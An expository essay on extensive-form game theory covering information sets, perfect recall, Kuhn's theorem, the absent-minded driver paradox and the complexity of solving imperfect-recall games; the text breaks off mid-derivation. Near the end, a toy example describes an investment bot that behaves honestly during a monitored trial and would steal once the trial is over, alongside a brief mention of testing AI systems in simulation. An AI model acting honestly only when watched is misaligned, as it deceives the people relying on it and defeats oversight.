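# The absent-minded driver, perfect recall, and which extensive-form games agents can play

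## Games drawn as trees, and what it takes to play them

An extensive-form game describes a game as a tree. Play starts at the root, and at each fork a player, or chance, picks a branch. The game ends when no forks remain, and the players receive their payoffs. The tree also records what each player knows at each of their moves, so it can represent a poker hand or a sealed auction as well as a game like chess, where both players can see the whole board. Hillas and Kvasov, in *Backward Induction in Games without Perfect Recall*, trace the model to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose games proceeded in stages, and to the mathematician Harold Kuhn, who generalised their definition in 1950 and 1953.

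Many trees satisfy the definition, but satisfying it does not guarantee that people could play the game a tree represents.

### A card game with two moves

A small card game has all the parts. Slantchev's *Game Theory* (2009) borrows it from the economist Roger Myerson. Two players each put a dollar in a pot. Player 1 draws a card from a shuffled deck that is half red and half black, and looks at it without showing it to player 2. He then folds or raises. If he folds, he turns the card over, and he takes the pot if it is red and player 2 takes it if it is black. If he raises, he adds a dollar, and player 2 must pass or meet. If she passes, he takes the pot. If she meets, she adds a dollar and he turns the card over. He takes the pot if the card is red, and she takes it if the card is black.

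The tree for this game has eleven points, or nodes. The root is a chance move with two branches, red and black, each with probability ½. Each branch leads to a node where player 1 chooses between folding and raising. Folding ends the game, while raising leads to a node where player 2 chooses between meeting and passing, either of which ends the game. Each of the six endings has a payoff for each player, here the dollars won or lost. Player 1 gets +1 for folding on red, −1 for folding on black, and +1 whenever he raises and player 2 passes. If he raises and she meets, he gets +2 on red and −2 on black. Player 2's payoffs are player 1's with the sign reversed.

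The tree does not yet show who knows what. An information set is a set of decision points that the player moving there cannot tell apart. Player 1 has seen the card, so he can tell his two nodes apart, and each is its own information set. Player 2 has seen only the raise, so her two nodes form a single information set. Diagrams usually mark a shared information set with a dashed line or a box around the nodes.

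A player must have the same options at every node in an information set. Suppose player 2 had an extra option, which Slantchev calls "punt", at the black node only. If she could see this option, she would know the card, and if she couldn't, she would have no way to choose it only on black. Slantchev fixes this by letting her *try* to punt at both nodes, with the attempt succeeding on black and failing on red.

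A pure strategy assigns one action to each of a player's information sets, including any that the strategy itself keeps him from reaching. Player 1 has two information sets with two actions at each, so he has four pure strategies. Player 2 has one information set and two pure strategies, meet and pass. She cannot plan to meet on black and pass on red, since she won't know the color.

Even when both players have settled on pure strategies, the card is still random, so what a pair of plans is worth to a player is an expected payoff, the average of the payoffs at the possible endings, each weighted by its probability. Say player 1 folds on black and raises on red, and player 2 meets. Half the time the card is black and he loses a dollar, and half the time it is red and he wins two:

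½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = ½.

Computing the same sum for every pair of plans gives a table of player 1's expected payoffs, which game theorists call the strategic (or normal) form of the game.

| Player 1's plan | Player 2 meets | Player 2 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Raise on both colours | 0 | 1 |
| Raise on black, fold on red | −½ | 1 |
| Fold on black, raise on red | ½ | 0 |
| Fold on both colours | 0 | 0 |

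Player 1 can't count on making half a dollar, because if player 2 works out that he raises only on red, she will pass every time and he will make nothing on average. He needs to bluff sometimes, and he can randomise his bluffs in two ways. One is a mixed strategy, in which he makes one random draw before play and then follows the complete plan he has drawn. Suppose he picks "raise on both colours" with probability ⅓ and "fold on black, raise on red" with probability ⅔. If she meets, he expects ⅓ × 0 + ⅔ × ½ = ⅓, and if she passes, he expects ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0 = ⅓, so he makes a third of a dollar on average whatever she does.

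With a behavioural strategy, player 1 randomises during play, making a separate random draw at each information set he reaches, with probabilities fixed for that set. On black he rolls a die and raises on a one or a two, and on red he always raises. Every ending then has the same probability as under the mixed strategy. Slantchev repeats a comparison by the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which a pure strategy is a book of instructions with a page for each information set, a mixed strategy is a random pick from a library of such books, and a behavioural strategy is a single book whose pages each prescribe a lottery. The choice between mixed and behavioural strategies makes no difference to player 1 in the card game, but it can matter a great deal for players who forget.

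### What an information set claims

Player 2 can still form a belief about the card at her information set. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) write in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* that a decision maker knows which information set he is at and cannot distinguish the points inside it, but can still make inferences and form a belief. If player 2 knows that player 1 always raises on red and raises a third of the time on black, she can infer that a raise comes from a red card with probability ½ ÷ (½ + ½ × ⅓) = ¾. She cannot, however, observe anything that differs between the red node and the black one.

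So an information set is a claim that when an agent comes to move, nothing available to them will distinguish these points. Drawing the dashed line is easy, but in a real game something has to make the claim true. In the card game, it is true because the agent sees only the back of the card.

The tree does not show why a player lacks a piece of information. The player may never have received it, or may have received it and forgotten it. Battigalli and Generoso (2022), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, criticize the standard notation for mixing a description of the rules with a description of players' memory. Kuhn had explained perfect recall, the condition that players remember what they knew and did at earlier moves, in terms of what the rules *allow* them to remember. Battigalli and Generoso reply that it is unclear how rules could stop anyone from remembering, since memory is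 a feature of the person and not of the game. They would rather describe a game by the messages each player receives during play, such as "It is your turn" on an online platform or in a laboratory experiment, and then describe the player's memory separately.

Their format suits this question because it draws attention to what an organiser controls. An organiser can withhold a message or word it vaguely, but cannot make a player forget one they have received.

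Even withholding information from a player takes care, because he may infer it from the number of messages he gets. In one of Battigalli and Generoso's examples, a committee works through an online platform. Ann, the chair, can refer a matter straight to Dave or send it to Bob and Chloe, and if they both give a certain answer, it goes on to Dave. Dave gets the same message either way, and the rules are meant to keep him from knowing which route the matter took. Suppose the platform also sends Dave a harmless-looking notice, "Ann just moved", when the matter goes to Bob and Chloe. Dave isn't told what Ann chose, but when his turn comes he can work it out, since he will have two messages if the matter went through Bob and Chloe and one if it came straight from Ann. The platform can keep the two routes indistinguishable to him by not sending the notice.

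Battigalli and Generoso don't discuss another way information can leak. If the long route takes longer and Dave has a watch, he can work out the route from the arrival time of a single message. Here the platform can prevent this too, by delaying a direct referral for as long as Bob and Chloe would have needed.

### What counts as playing the tree

In *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (2015), Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer ask whether every extensive-form game corresponds to a protocol that real agents could carry out. They give two reasons for asking. If some games don't correspond to one, the playable games form a natural subclass that may be easier to analyse and compute with. Also, people who design protocols use game trees to describe them, and may be misled if a tree can describe an impossible protocol.

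Whether agents can play a game depends on what one accepts as an implementation. The agents have to move in the order the tree gives. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, observe that in Kuhn's formulation one first lays out the sequence of moves and only then sorts the nodes into information sets. Swapping two moves produces a different tree, and finding a way to play the new tree doesn't show that anybody could play the old one. The two trees may still be equivalent for working out what rational players would do. In an example from Slantchev, one person proposes a division of two objects and another accepts or rejects it without having seen the proposal. He treats the tree in which the proposer moves first as equivalent to the one in which the responder does.

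Jakobsen and colleagues also require at least one unit of time to pass between successive moves in the tree. The unit can be any length, as long as the organiser cannot shrink the gaps to nothing and treat successive moves as simultaneous.

Each agent must also learn what their information sets allow them to know and nothing more, so player 1 must see the card. In judging this, Jakobsen and colleagues assume that the players know the protocol, including its timetable, so an organiser can't rely on their ignorance of it. Dave can infer something from a second message because he knows how the committee works.

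Writing down a complete strategy in advance and handing it to a referee doesn't count as playing a game tree, although every player could do it. In the card game, player 1 would submit "fold on black, raise on red", player 2 would submit "meet", and the referee would draw a card, look up the instructions and pay out. The expected payoffs are the ones in the table above, because the strategic form lists what happens when players choose whole plans without seeing each other's. Slantchev points out that this form omits the timing of moves, and that the analyst can do without that information in a great many situations.

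But this scheme avoids actually playing the tree. Player 2 fills in a form before the card is dealt, so she never has to respond to a raise while wondering about the card. Nobody is ever at an information set, so the scheme doesn't test whether a player there would be unable to tell its nodes apart. Jakobsen and colleagues write that it "violates the natural interpretation of the extensive form".

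The scheme also works for every finite tree, however much forgetting the tree contains, so it can't help us find out which trees agents can play. Suppose player 1 gets one more move in the card game, in which he may double the stakes or leave them alone after player 2 meets. If we put the red node and the black node of this new move into one information set, the drawing is accurate only if he has forgotten the colour of the card he looked at a minute ago. At a real table, he would still remember it. But his form has only one line for the doubling decision, and the referee copies the answer from that line whichever card came up. Jakobsen and colleagues also object that the scheme would let people play games of imperfect recall (games in which some player fails to keep what they knew or did) just as well as any others.

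One could also avoid the doubling problem by having a colleague who never saw the card make that decision for player 1. Heymann and colleagues report that Kuhn already spoke of a separate agent for each information set in order to "personalize the interpretation". But then player 1 is a team, and the game no longer has a single person who looks at the card and later decides about the stakes.

With whole strategies ruled out and each player a single continuing agent, some trees cannot be implemented because they require a player to forget. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, a one-player problem from Piccione and Rubinstein's paper, in which a motorist at a motorway exit cannot tell whether he has already passed an identical one. Piccione and Rubinstein stipulate that their decision maker may not use any external device to keep track of what he would otherwise forget. An organiser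 could take away real players' writing materials, but the players might still remember what they had done. Game theorists mostly avoid the difficulty by assuming perfect recall, which excludes all such trees.

A tree may instead require a player not to know what time it is. Jakobsen and colleagues prove that agents with a sense of time, such as people with access to a clock, cannot play every finite game of perfect recall move by move in the order of the tree. In some of these games, every timetable lets at least one player learn something from when their turn comes. Jakobsen and colleagues suspect that many researchers believe perfect recall is enough to make any finite game playable in this way, at least in principle.

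## Perfect recall and the ways it can fail

To specify what a player with perfect recall remembers, Piccione and Rubinstein define a player's experience at a point of the tree as the list, in order, of the information sets at which the player has moved on the way to that point and the actions they took there. The list ends with the information set they are at now. A player has perfect recall if their experience is the same at any two points in the same information set. A game has perfect recall if all its players do, and otherwise it has imperfect recall.

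In the card game, player 2 moves only once, so her experience is the same one-item list at the red and black nodes. She doesn't know the card, but she never knew it, so she has forgotten nothing. Player 1 fails the test if we give him the extra doubling move with one information set for both colours, because his experience is "red card, raise, doubling decision" at one node and "black card, raise, doubling decision" at the other.

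Kuhn defined perfect recall differently, requiring that any pure strategy that allows a player to reach one point of an information set also allow them to reach all the others. In *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that this is equivalent to a later definition by the economist Reinhard Selten and to the textbook definition that Piccione and Rubinstein follow, even for games that never end. They also cite a proof by Ritzberger that Kuhn's condition contains two requirements about memory and one about the order of past, present and future.

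### Three ways to forget

Piccione and Rubinstein illustrate imperfect recall with three one-player problems, which differ in what the player forgets. The payoffs below for the first two problems are invented, but they lead to the same results as those reported for the paper's versions.

In their Example 2, the player forgets something he learned. Chance picks left or right with equal probability, and he sees which. He can stop, for a payoff of 2 after left and 1 after right, or go on to a final choice between L and R. By then he has forgotten what chance picked, and he gets 3 if his choice matches it and 0 if not. If he could remember, he would always go on and get 3. Since he can't, his best plan is to stop after left, go on after right, and choose R, for an expected payoff of ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.5. This plan partly makes up for his forgetting, because he goes on only after right and can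 therefore infer at the final choice that chance picked right.

In Example 3, the player forgets something he did. He chooses L or R, and then chooses l or r without remembering his first choice. Suppose L followed by l gives a payoff of 2, R followed by r gives 3, and a mismatch gives 0. His best plan is R and then r, and he gets 3 by sticking to it, so forgetting does not lower his payoff.

In Example 1, the absent-minded driver, both motorway exits belong to one information set, so a driver who continues past the first exit comes to the same information set again. His experience at the first exit consists only of the information set, and by the second it has grown to include "continue" and the information set again. This is absentmindedness, in which one path of play passes through the same information set more than once. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) measures its degree by the most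 times a single path passes through one information set, which is two for the driver.

The driver has lost count of his own moves, and a clock would help him tell his two exits apart because he reaches one after the other. It wouldn't help the players in Examples 2 and 3 in this way, because the points each player confuses are equally deep in the tree and an organiser can have him reach them at the same hour. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) assumes throughout that players know how many actions have been played whenever they move, and notes that this already rules out absentmindedness.

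Kuhn in 1953 and Selten in 1975 defined extensive-form games so that no path may cross an information set twice. John Isbell dropped this requirement in 1957. According to Hillas and Kvasov, he called games that meet it linear and the wider class nonlinear. They also say the topic became well known only with Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger side with Kuhn, based on an argument about what a choice is. In their formalism, a choice is the set of final outcomes it leaves open, and two choices available at the same moment can't overlap. The driver has three possible outcomes: he leaves at the first exit, leaves at the second, or never leaves. If "exit" is a single choice covering both places, it must contain the first two outcomes. "Continue" must contain the last two, since continuing past the first exit leaves both open. Both choices then contain the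 outcome "leaves at the second exit", which isn't allowed. The driver's tree therefore doesn't fit one reasonable idea of a choice, but this doesn't prove that nobody could be in the driver's position.

### Replacing one draw with many

In the card game, player 1 could bluff by choosing a complete plan at random before play or by rolling a die when he saw a black card, with the same result. The first method is a mixed strategy and the second is a behavioural strategy. Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall can always replace a mixed strategy with a behavioural one that gives every ending the same probability, whatever the other players do.

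The lottery at a given information set depends on the plans in the mixed strategy that agree with what the player has done so far. Each action's probability is the share of those plans' total probability that belongs to plans choosing it. This works because the player's experience is the same at every point of the information set, so the same plans are still possible at each point. If experiences differ, some plans may be possible at one point and not at another, and a single lottery may not work for every point. The reverse, replacing a behavioural strategy with a mixed one, requires only that there be no absentmindedness. Hillas and Kvasov credit Isbell with the first formal proof of this result.

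They also give a game, slightly modified from one of Kuhn's, in which the first replacement fails. A coin toss selects one of two players. The selected player either pays the other a dollar, which ends the game, or stays in. If the selected player stays in, player 1 chooses S or D without knowing who was selected, so if player 1 was selected, he has forgotten that he already moved. The selected player wins two dollars from the other after S and loses two dollars to the other after D.

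Player 1 would like to combine staying in with S, and paying with D. Suppose he chooses the plan "stay in, S" with probability ¼ and the plan "pay, D" with probability ¾. If player 2 always stays in when selected, the first plan is worth 0 to him and the second ½. If she always pays, the first is worth 3/2 and the second 0. He averages 3/8 of a dollar in both cases.

No behavioural strategy guarantees him anything. Let him stay in with probability *i* and choose S with probability *s*, in separate draws. His expected payoff is

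- (1 − *i*)(½ − 2*s*) if player 2 always stays in,
- *i*(2*s* − ½) if player 2 always pays.

If *s* is above ¼, the first of these can't be positive, and if *s* is below ¼, the second can't be. At exactly ¼ both are zero. So player 2 can always hold him to zero or less.

This also leaves the game without a Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by switching alone. Every finite game has one in mixed strategies, and with perfect recall Kuhn's theorem turns it into one in behavioural strategies. In this game, if player 2 responds as well as possible to player 1's behavioural strategy, player 1 gets at most zero. But whatever player 2 does, one of player 1's two plans gets him at least 3/8, so he would gain by switching. Wichardt published another two-player example in 2008. *Certifying Concavity and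 Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) describes a variation on it called the forgetful penalty shoot-out, in which the kicker picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking.

To use the mixed strategy, player 1 would have to remember at his final choice which plan he drew, although he supposedly can't remember whether he has moved. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, therefore treat behavioural strategies as the natural ones for forgetful players and accept that an equilibrium may then not exist.

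### When a lone player gains from randomising

A single player has no opponent to hide his plans from, and he can't gain by using a mixed strategy. Its payoff is an average of the payoffs of the plans in it, and at least one of those plans does at least as well as the average. Isbell showed that randomising separately at each decision during play can beat every pure strategy, but only if the player is absent-minded. Piccione and Rubinstein give a short proof.

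Suppose there is no absentmindedness, and take any behavioural strategy. Pick one information set and hold the probabilities everywhere else fixed. Each path crosses this information set at most once, so the probability of each ending contains at most one factor from its lottery. If the lottery gives action *a* the probability *b*(*a*), the player's expected payoff therefore has the form

*g* + Σ *b*(*a*) *g*(*a*),

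where *g* and the numbers *g*(*a*) don't depend on the lottery. The sum is a weighted average of the *g*(*a*), so the player loses nothing by always taking an action for which *g*(*a*) is largest. Do the same at every other information set in turn. The payoff never falls, and the result is a pure strategy.

In a tree with absentmindedness, some path leaves an information set by one action and later returns to it. Since every decision offers at least two actions, the player can take a different one the second time. Suppose one ending that follows this different action has payoff 1 and all other endings have payoff 0. No pure strategy reaches that ending, because a pure strategy takes the same action on both visits. A behavioural strategy that gives every action positive probability sometimes reaches it.

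In the smallest case, a player who cannot tell two exits apart gets 1 for continuing at the first and leaving at the second, and 0 otherwise. If he continues with probability *x* at each exit, his expected payoff is *x*(1 − *x*). Both pure strategies give him 0, while tossing a coin at each exit gives him an expected payoff of ¼. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver has different payoffs for the other endings, but he also does better by tossing a coin than by following either pure strategy.

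### Keeping to the plan

With perfect recall, it also doesn't matter whether a player decides before the game or during it. A strategy is time consistent if the player never reaches an information set where he would prefer a different strategy for the rest of the game. In a single-player game with perfect recall, a strategy is optimal before play if and only if it is time consistent.

This agreement fails in Example 2. The player's best plan is to stop if chance picks left, for a payoff of 2. But once he sees that chance has picked left, he would rather continue and choose L, for a payoff of 3. This works only if his later self chooses L, and his later self will not remember the change of plan. So whether he can do better than 2 depends on whether a decision made now binds him at the final choice. The game tree doesn't specify this, and Piccione and Rubinstein argue that a complete model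 would have to.

The disagreement can also go the other way. *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games* (Kline, 2005) describes a one-player game in which a strategy worth 3/2 passes every test during play, because at each information set the player does as well as he can from there on. Another strategy is worth 2, but none of the tests requires him to compare strategies for the game as a whole.

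Perfect recall is more than is needed for planning and acting to agree, though. Kline reports that they still agree if players remember everything they observed and forget only their own actions, as in Example 3. They agree even under a weaker condition called A-loss recall, which lets a player forget what he learned if he has also forgotten an action of his own that separates the two histories he can no longer tell apart. Example 2 fails this condition because a chance move separates its histories.

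In Example 3, checking a plan one action at a time can still miss the best plan. Playing L and then l gives a payoff of 2. Changing either action alone creates a mismatch and gives 0, so the player has to change both to reach 3. With perfect recall, a plan is optimal if no single change improves it at any information set, reached or not, provided the player's beliefs are consistent. Analysts can therefore solve problems with perfect recall one move at a time, starting from the end.

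### What forgetting does to computation

A player with twenty information sets and two actions at each has 2²⁰ pure strategies, more than a million. A table of payoffs for pure strategies therefore soon becomes too large to write down as the game grows. von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, proposed replacing such tables with the sequence form, which grows only in proportion to the game tree.

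The sequence form gives each sequence of a player's own actions a number, the probability that the player's choices allow that sequence. With perfect recall, exactly one sequence leads to each information set, so the player with twenty information sets needs 41 numbers, one for each of the forty actions and one for the empty sequence. If player 1 in the card game remembers the colour when he decides about doubling, the numbers for "raise on black, then double" and "raise on black, then leave the stakes alone" must add up to the number for "raise on black". All the constraints are sums like this one, so a computer can solve a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

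If player 1 forgets the colour, two sequences lead to the same doubling decision, and he must double with the same probability after each. That condition sets one ratio equal to another, so it is no longer linear.

The difficulty goes beyond this method. *The Complexity of Two-Person Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form* (Koller and Megiddo, 1992) gives an algorithm for games with perfect recall whose running time is polynomial in the size of the tree. It also proves that deciding whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

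Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen proved in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance* that even a lone player in a game without chance moves can face an NP-hard problem. They start from a standard hard problem, which is to decide whether one assignment of true and false satisfies all of *m* clauses with three variables each. They turn it into a game for an absent-minded player, with *m* = 2ᵏ.

The player first makes 2*k* choices between left and right, in *k* pairs, all at one information set. If both choices in any pair are the same, the game ends and pays 0. Otherwise the pairs encode a binary number that selects a clause. The player then sets the three variables in that clause without knowing which clause it is, and gets 1 if the clause is true. If he goes left with probability *p*, he reaches each clause with probability (*p*(1 − *p*))ᵏ, which is at most 1/*m*². There are *m* clauses, so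 his expected payoff is at most 1/*m*, and he achieves this only if *p* = 1/2 and his truth values satisfy every clause. Deciding whether 1/*m* is attainable would therefore solve the original problem. Finding the best pure strategy for a game of this kind takes only linear time, so the problem is hard only because the player can randomise.

The best probability can be irrational. In another of Hansen and colleagues' games, the expected payoff is −2*p*³ − (1 − *p*)³, which is highest at *p* = √2 − 1.

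Expressions like these are polynomials, and Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020) show in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* that any polynomial can arise this way. For example, 3*x*² + 5*xy* − 8*y*² − 1 is the expected payoff of a game in which chance first picks one of the four terms with equal probability. If chance picks the first term, the player gets 12 for making the choice that has probability *x* twice in a row, at the same information set, and 0 otherwise. This branch adds ¼ × *x*² × 12 = 3*x*² to the expected payoff, and the other terms work the same way. So finding the best behavioural strategy for a forgetful player is as hard as maximising an arbitrary polynomial when each variable lies between 0 and 1.

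The polynomial contains squares and higher powers only if there is absentmindedness. Otherwise, by Isbell's argument, its maximum occurs where every probability is 0 or 1. In that case, deciding whether one player can attain a given payoff is NP-complete, meaning NP-hard but with answers that are easy to check. With absentmindedness, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

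Later work looks for games with imperfect recall that are easier to solve. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, convert games without absentmindedness into equivalent games with A-loss recall, partly by reordering a player's actions, and find a new class of games that can be solved in polynomial time. Zheng and colleagues note that the converted game may be exponentially larger. They instead use a method from polynomial optimisation that computes successively tighter upper bounds on the best payoff. In one-player games without absentmindedness, the bound becomes exact after a number of steps that depends on the number of information sets.

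Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested algorithms on 61 one-player problems. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer if it finishes, solved only tiny problems, so the researchers settled for strategies that, to a first approximation, no small change in the probabilities would improve. Regret matching, a family of algorithms previously used mainly for two-player games such as poker, found such strategies much faster than the usual methods, often by orders of magnitude.

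### What a better memory is worth

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure how much a player loses by forgetting. They split each of the player's information sets just enough to give him perfect recall, without telling him anything he never knew. The value of recall is his payoff in the new game divided by his payoff in the old one. In Example 2, with the payoffs used above, it is 3 ÷ 2.5 = 1.2.

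For a single player who plays optimally, the loss can come only from absentmindedness or chance moves. If a game has neither, the path to the best ending crosses each information set at most once, so the player can write down a plan for that path and follow it without remembering anything else. That is why the player in Example 3 lost nothing.

Either source can make the loss arbitrarily large. In one of Berker and colleagues' examples, a player, Lenny, must choose L for the first half of *n* rounds and R for the second half, and his memory is reset after each round. With perfect recall he always succeeds. Without it, his best strategy is to toss a coin each round, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds. In another example, Dory sees chance pick one of *n* options and must name it twice, but she has forgotten it by the second time, so she succeeds with probability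 1/*n*.

In games with several players, a better memory can hurt everyone. Suppose Alice is considering an investment bot, Bobble, that begins with a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, Alice finds out and leaves with a small compensation. If it cheats afterwards, it keeps her money. A Bobble that can't remember whether the trial is over does best to behave honestly throughout, because the trial might still be running when it cheats. Alice can then trust it, and both gain. If Bobble has perfect recall, it will behave honestly during the trial and steal later, and Alice, who foresees this, will never start the trial.

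### Realism or convenience

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger argue that perfect recall is part of rationality, so a game without it doesn't properly represent rational players and the assumption is mandatory. Examples 2 and 3 make this hard to accept in general, because their players know that they will forget, choose the best plan available to someone who will, and make no error of reasoning. Forgetting limits what they can do, much as never having seen the card limits player 2.

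People plainly do not have perfect recall. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) observes that even behavioural game theory, which aims to describe real human players, usually assumes it. The paper gives a better reason for leaving out games with imperfect recall, which is that people forget all the time, but "we do not reliably forget things according to well-specified rules". A game tree with imperfect recall specifies exactly what a player will have forgotten at each move, and hardly anyone fits such a specification. Piccione and Rubinstein thought that only a model that clearly explained some economic phenomenon would show that imperfect recall was relevant to economics, and they did not offer one.

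Convenience explains more of perfect recall's popularity. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes perfect recall as a technical assumption that is common because it simplifies so much, citing fast algorithms as an example. Convenience also explains why the assumption excludes so many games. If the only aim were to keep planning and acting in agreement, A-loss recall would be enough, and games like Example 3 would not need to be excluded.

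The argument from human memory has less force when the player isn't a person. Poker-solving programs merge situations that a player could tell apart, to make the game small enough to handle. Two bridge partners who can't show each other their cards behave like one player who keeps forgetting half of what he has seen. Tewolde and colleagues add two more examples: software that must delete private data after use, and AI systems that developers test in simulation and that must not remember whether they have been in one before.

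A programmer could build the player of Example 2 by deleting one record before the final choice. To build the absent-minded driver, the programmer would also have to prevent the program from reading a clock or counting its own moves.

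## The absent-minded driver's plan and its revision on the road

Piccione and Rubinstein's driver sits in a bar, planning his journey home. He must take the motorway and leave at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both exits, he cannot turn back and must spend the night at a motel at the end of the road, worth 1. The two intersections look alike, and he knows while still in the bar that when he reaches one, he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

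More ordinary versions of the driver's problem are common. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, mention that two of their mothers take daily blood pressure pills and often can't remember whether they have taken that day's pill.

### Planning in the bar

If the driver cannot randomise, he has two plans. Exiting whenever he sees an intersection gives him 0, because he leaves at the first one. Continuing whenever he sees one takes him to the motel and gives him 1. Neither plan gets him home, but he should plan to continue because 1 is the higher payoff.

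He does better by tossing a coin at each intersection. Half the time he leaves at the first exit, a quarter of the time he gets home, and a quarter of the time he reaches the motel, so his expected payoff is ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 1 = 1.25. If he instead tossed once in the bar and did the same thing at both intersections, he would average only ½.

Now let *p* be the probability that he continues at an intersection. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so his expected payoff is

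*p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3. His best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3 and exit with probability 1/3. This gives him an expected payoff of 4/3 and a 2/9 chance of getting home.

Levati and colleagues give a general formula for the best *p*. If the first exit, the second exit and the motel are worth *a*, *b* and *c*, and the second exit is worth the most, the best *p* is (*b* − *a*) ÷ [2(*b* − *c*)], or 1 if that is larger than 1. So if the motel were worth 2 or more and the exits kept their values, the driver would do best to always drive on.

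### Second thoughts at an intersection

Suppose first that he has no coin, and that he comes to an intersection having planned to continue. Since his plan takes him past both intersections, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting would give him 0 at the first and 4 at the second, or 2 on average, while continuing gives him 1. He now wants to exit, although in the bar he was certain that he would be in this position.

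If he keeps thinking, his reasoning becomes circular. He would have exited at the first intersection if he had reasoned this way there, so he must be at the first intersection now and should continue. Whether his pure plan is to exit or to continue, he finds a reason to change it when he reconsiders at an intersection.

The trouble persists if he can randomise. Let α be the probability he gives to being at the first intersection. If he is there, the whole trip is still ahead of him, and continuing with probability *p* is worth what it was worth in the bar. If he is at the second, it is worth *p* + 4(1 − *p*), because only home and the motel are left. Piccione and Rubinstein have him choose *p* to maximise

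α[*p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)] + (1 − α)[*p* + 4(1 − *p*)].

The slope of this expression is 7α − 3 − 6α*p*. Setting it to zero gives *p* = (7α − 3)/(6α). When α is below 3/7 this is negative, and the driver does best to exit for certain, so the full answer is

*p* = max(0, (7α − 3)/(6α)).

With α = 1 he faces the same problem he solved in the bar, and the formula gives 2/3. If he has any doubt that this is the first intersection, he wants to exit more often than he planned.

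If the driver follows his plan on 300 nights, he will reach the first intersection 300 times and the second about 200 times. The first accounts for 300 of the 500 visits, so when he reaches an intersection, his probability α of being at the first is 0.6. Other ways of setting α have defenders, and Piccione and Rubinstein find one of them reasonable. With α = 0.6, the formula gives *p* = 1/3, so he now wants to exit two times in three instead of the one in three he planned.

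The change looks profitable because the driver assumes he has followed the old plan until now. On that assumption, Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, computes that the new plan is worth 9/5 from where the driver stands and the old one 8/5. But if he revises his plan this way every night, he exits with probability 2/3 at every intersection he reaches. His expected payoff for the whole trip is then 4 × ⅓ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓ = 1, the same as if he never exited.

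Levati and colleagues tested whether real people revise in this way. For each of 56 road maps, participants first planned by filling an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew from the same urn at both intersections. In the second stage, each map came up twice among 144 decisions, and participants filled a new urn each time. There were too many maps for them to remember which they had already seen. In all four versions of the experiment and for ten sets of payoffs, they put in more "exit" balls than when planning. Whether or not it is wise, people do change their plans in the direction of the formula.

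### The only stable plan

A driver who switches to *p* = 1/3 will want to switch again. If he believes he continues with probability 1/3, he must think it more likely that he is at the first intersection, and so he wants to continue more often.

Yudkowsky, in *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, works this out for any starting plan. If the driver believes that he continues with probability *q*, the odds that he is at the first intersection rather than the second are 1 to *q*, so α = 1/(1 + *q*). Putting this into the formula gives

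*p* = (4 − 3*q*)/6.

Starting from a 2/3 probability of continuing, the driver revises to 1/3, then to 1/2, then to 5/12. Each revision halves his distance from 4/9. A plan is stable only if reviewing it leads back to it, which requires *q* = (4 − 3*q*)/6, or 9*q* = 4. In the stable plan, he continues with probability 4/9 and exits with probability 5/9.

At the planning stage, the stable plan is worth 4 × 4/9 × 5/9 + (4/9)² = 96/81, or about 1.19, while the best plan is worth 108/81. The stable plan also does worse than tossing a fair coin at each intersection.

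Piccione and Rubinstein require the driver's beliefs at an intersection to be consistent with the strategy he is reconsidering. Under this requirement, his only time-consistent strategy is to exit with probability 5/9. If he had perfect recall, his only time-consistent strategy would also have to be optimal, but this one is not.

They also warn against reading too much into time consistency. It is only a test of whether some other rule would look better to the driver once he is on the road, assuming he could commit himself to that rule. It does not describe how anyone makes decisions there. If the driver knows that he may revise his plan again at the next intersection, he is naive to trust that commitment.

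### A conflict without coins

The driver's change of plan might be due to his inability to randomise. Without a coin, he chooses from a list that leaves out his best option, and Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, who wrote two replies to the original paper, did not find that case particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) disagree in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. They think rationality concerns choice from whatever alternatives a person has, which may not include a randomising device.

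This argument does not apply to their Example 4, because its optimal plan is pure even when the player may randomise as he likes. The player chooses L or R. If he chooses R, the game ends and he gets 0. If he chooses L, he faces the same choice again without knowing that he has already made it. He then comes to a different information set and chooses L or R. He gets 1 for L, L, L and 3 for L, R, R. He gets 0 for every other sequence.

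Let *a* be the probability of L at the first information set and *b* the probability of L at the second. His expected payoff is

*a*²*b* + 3*a*(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

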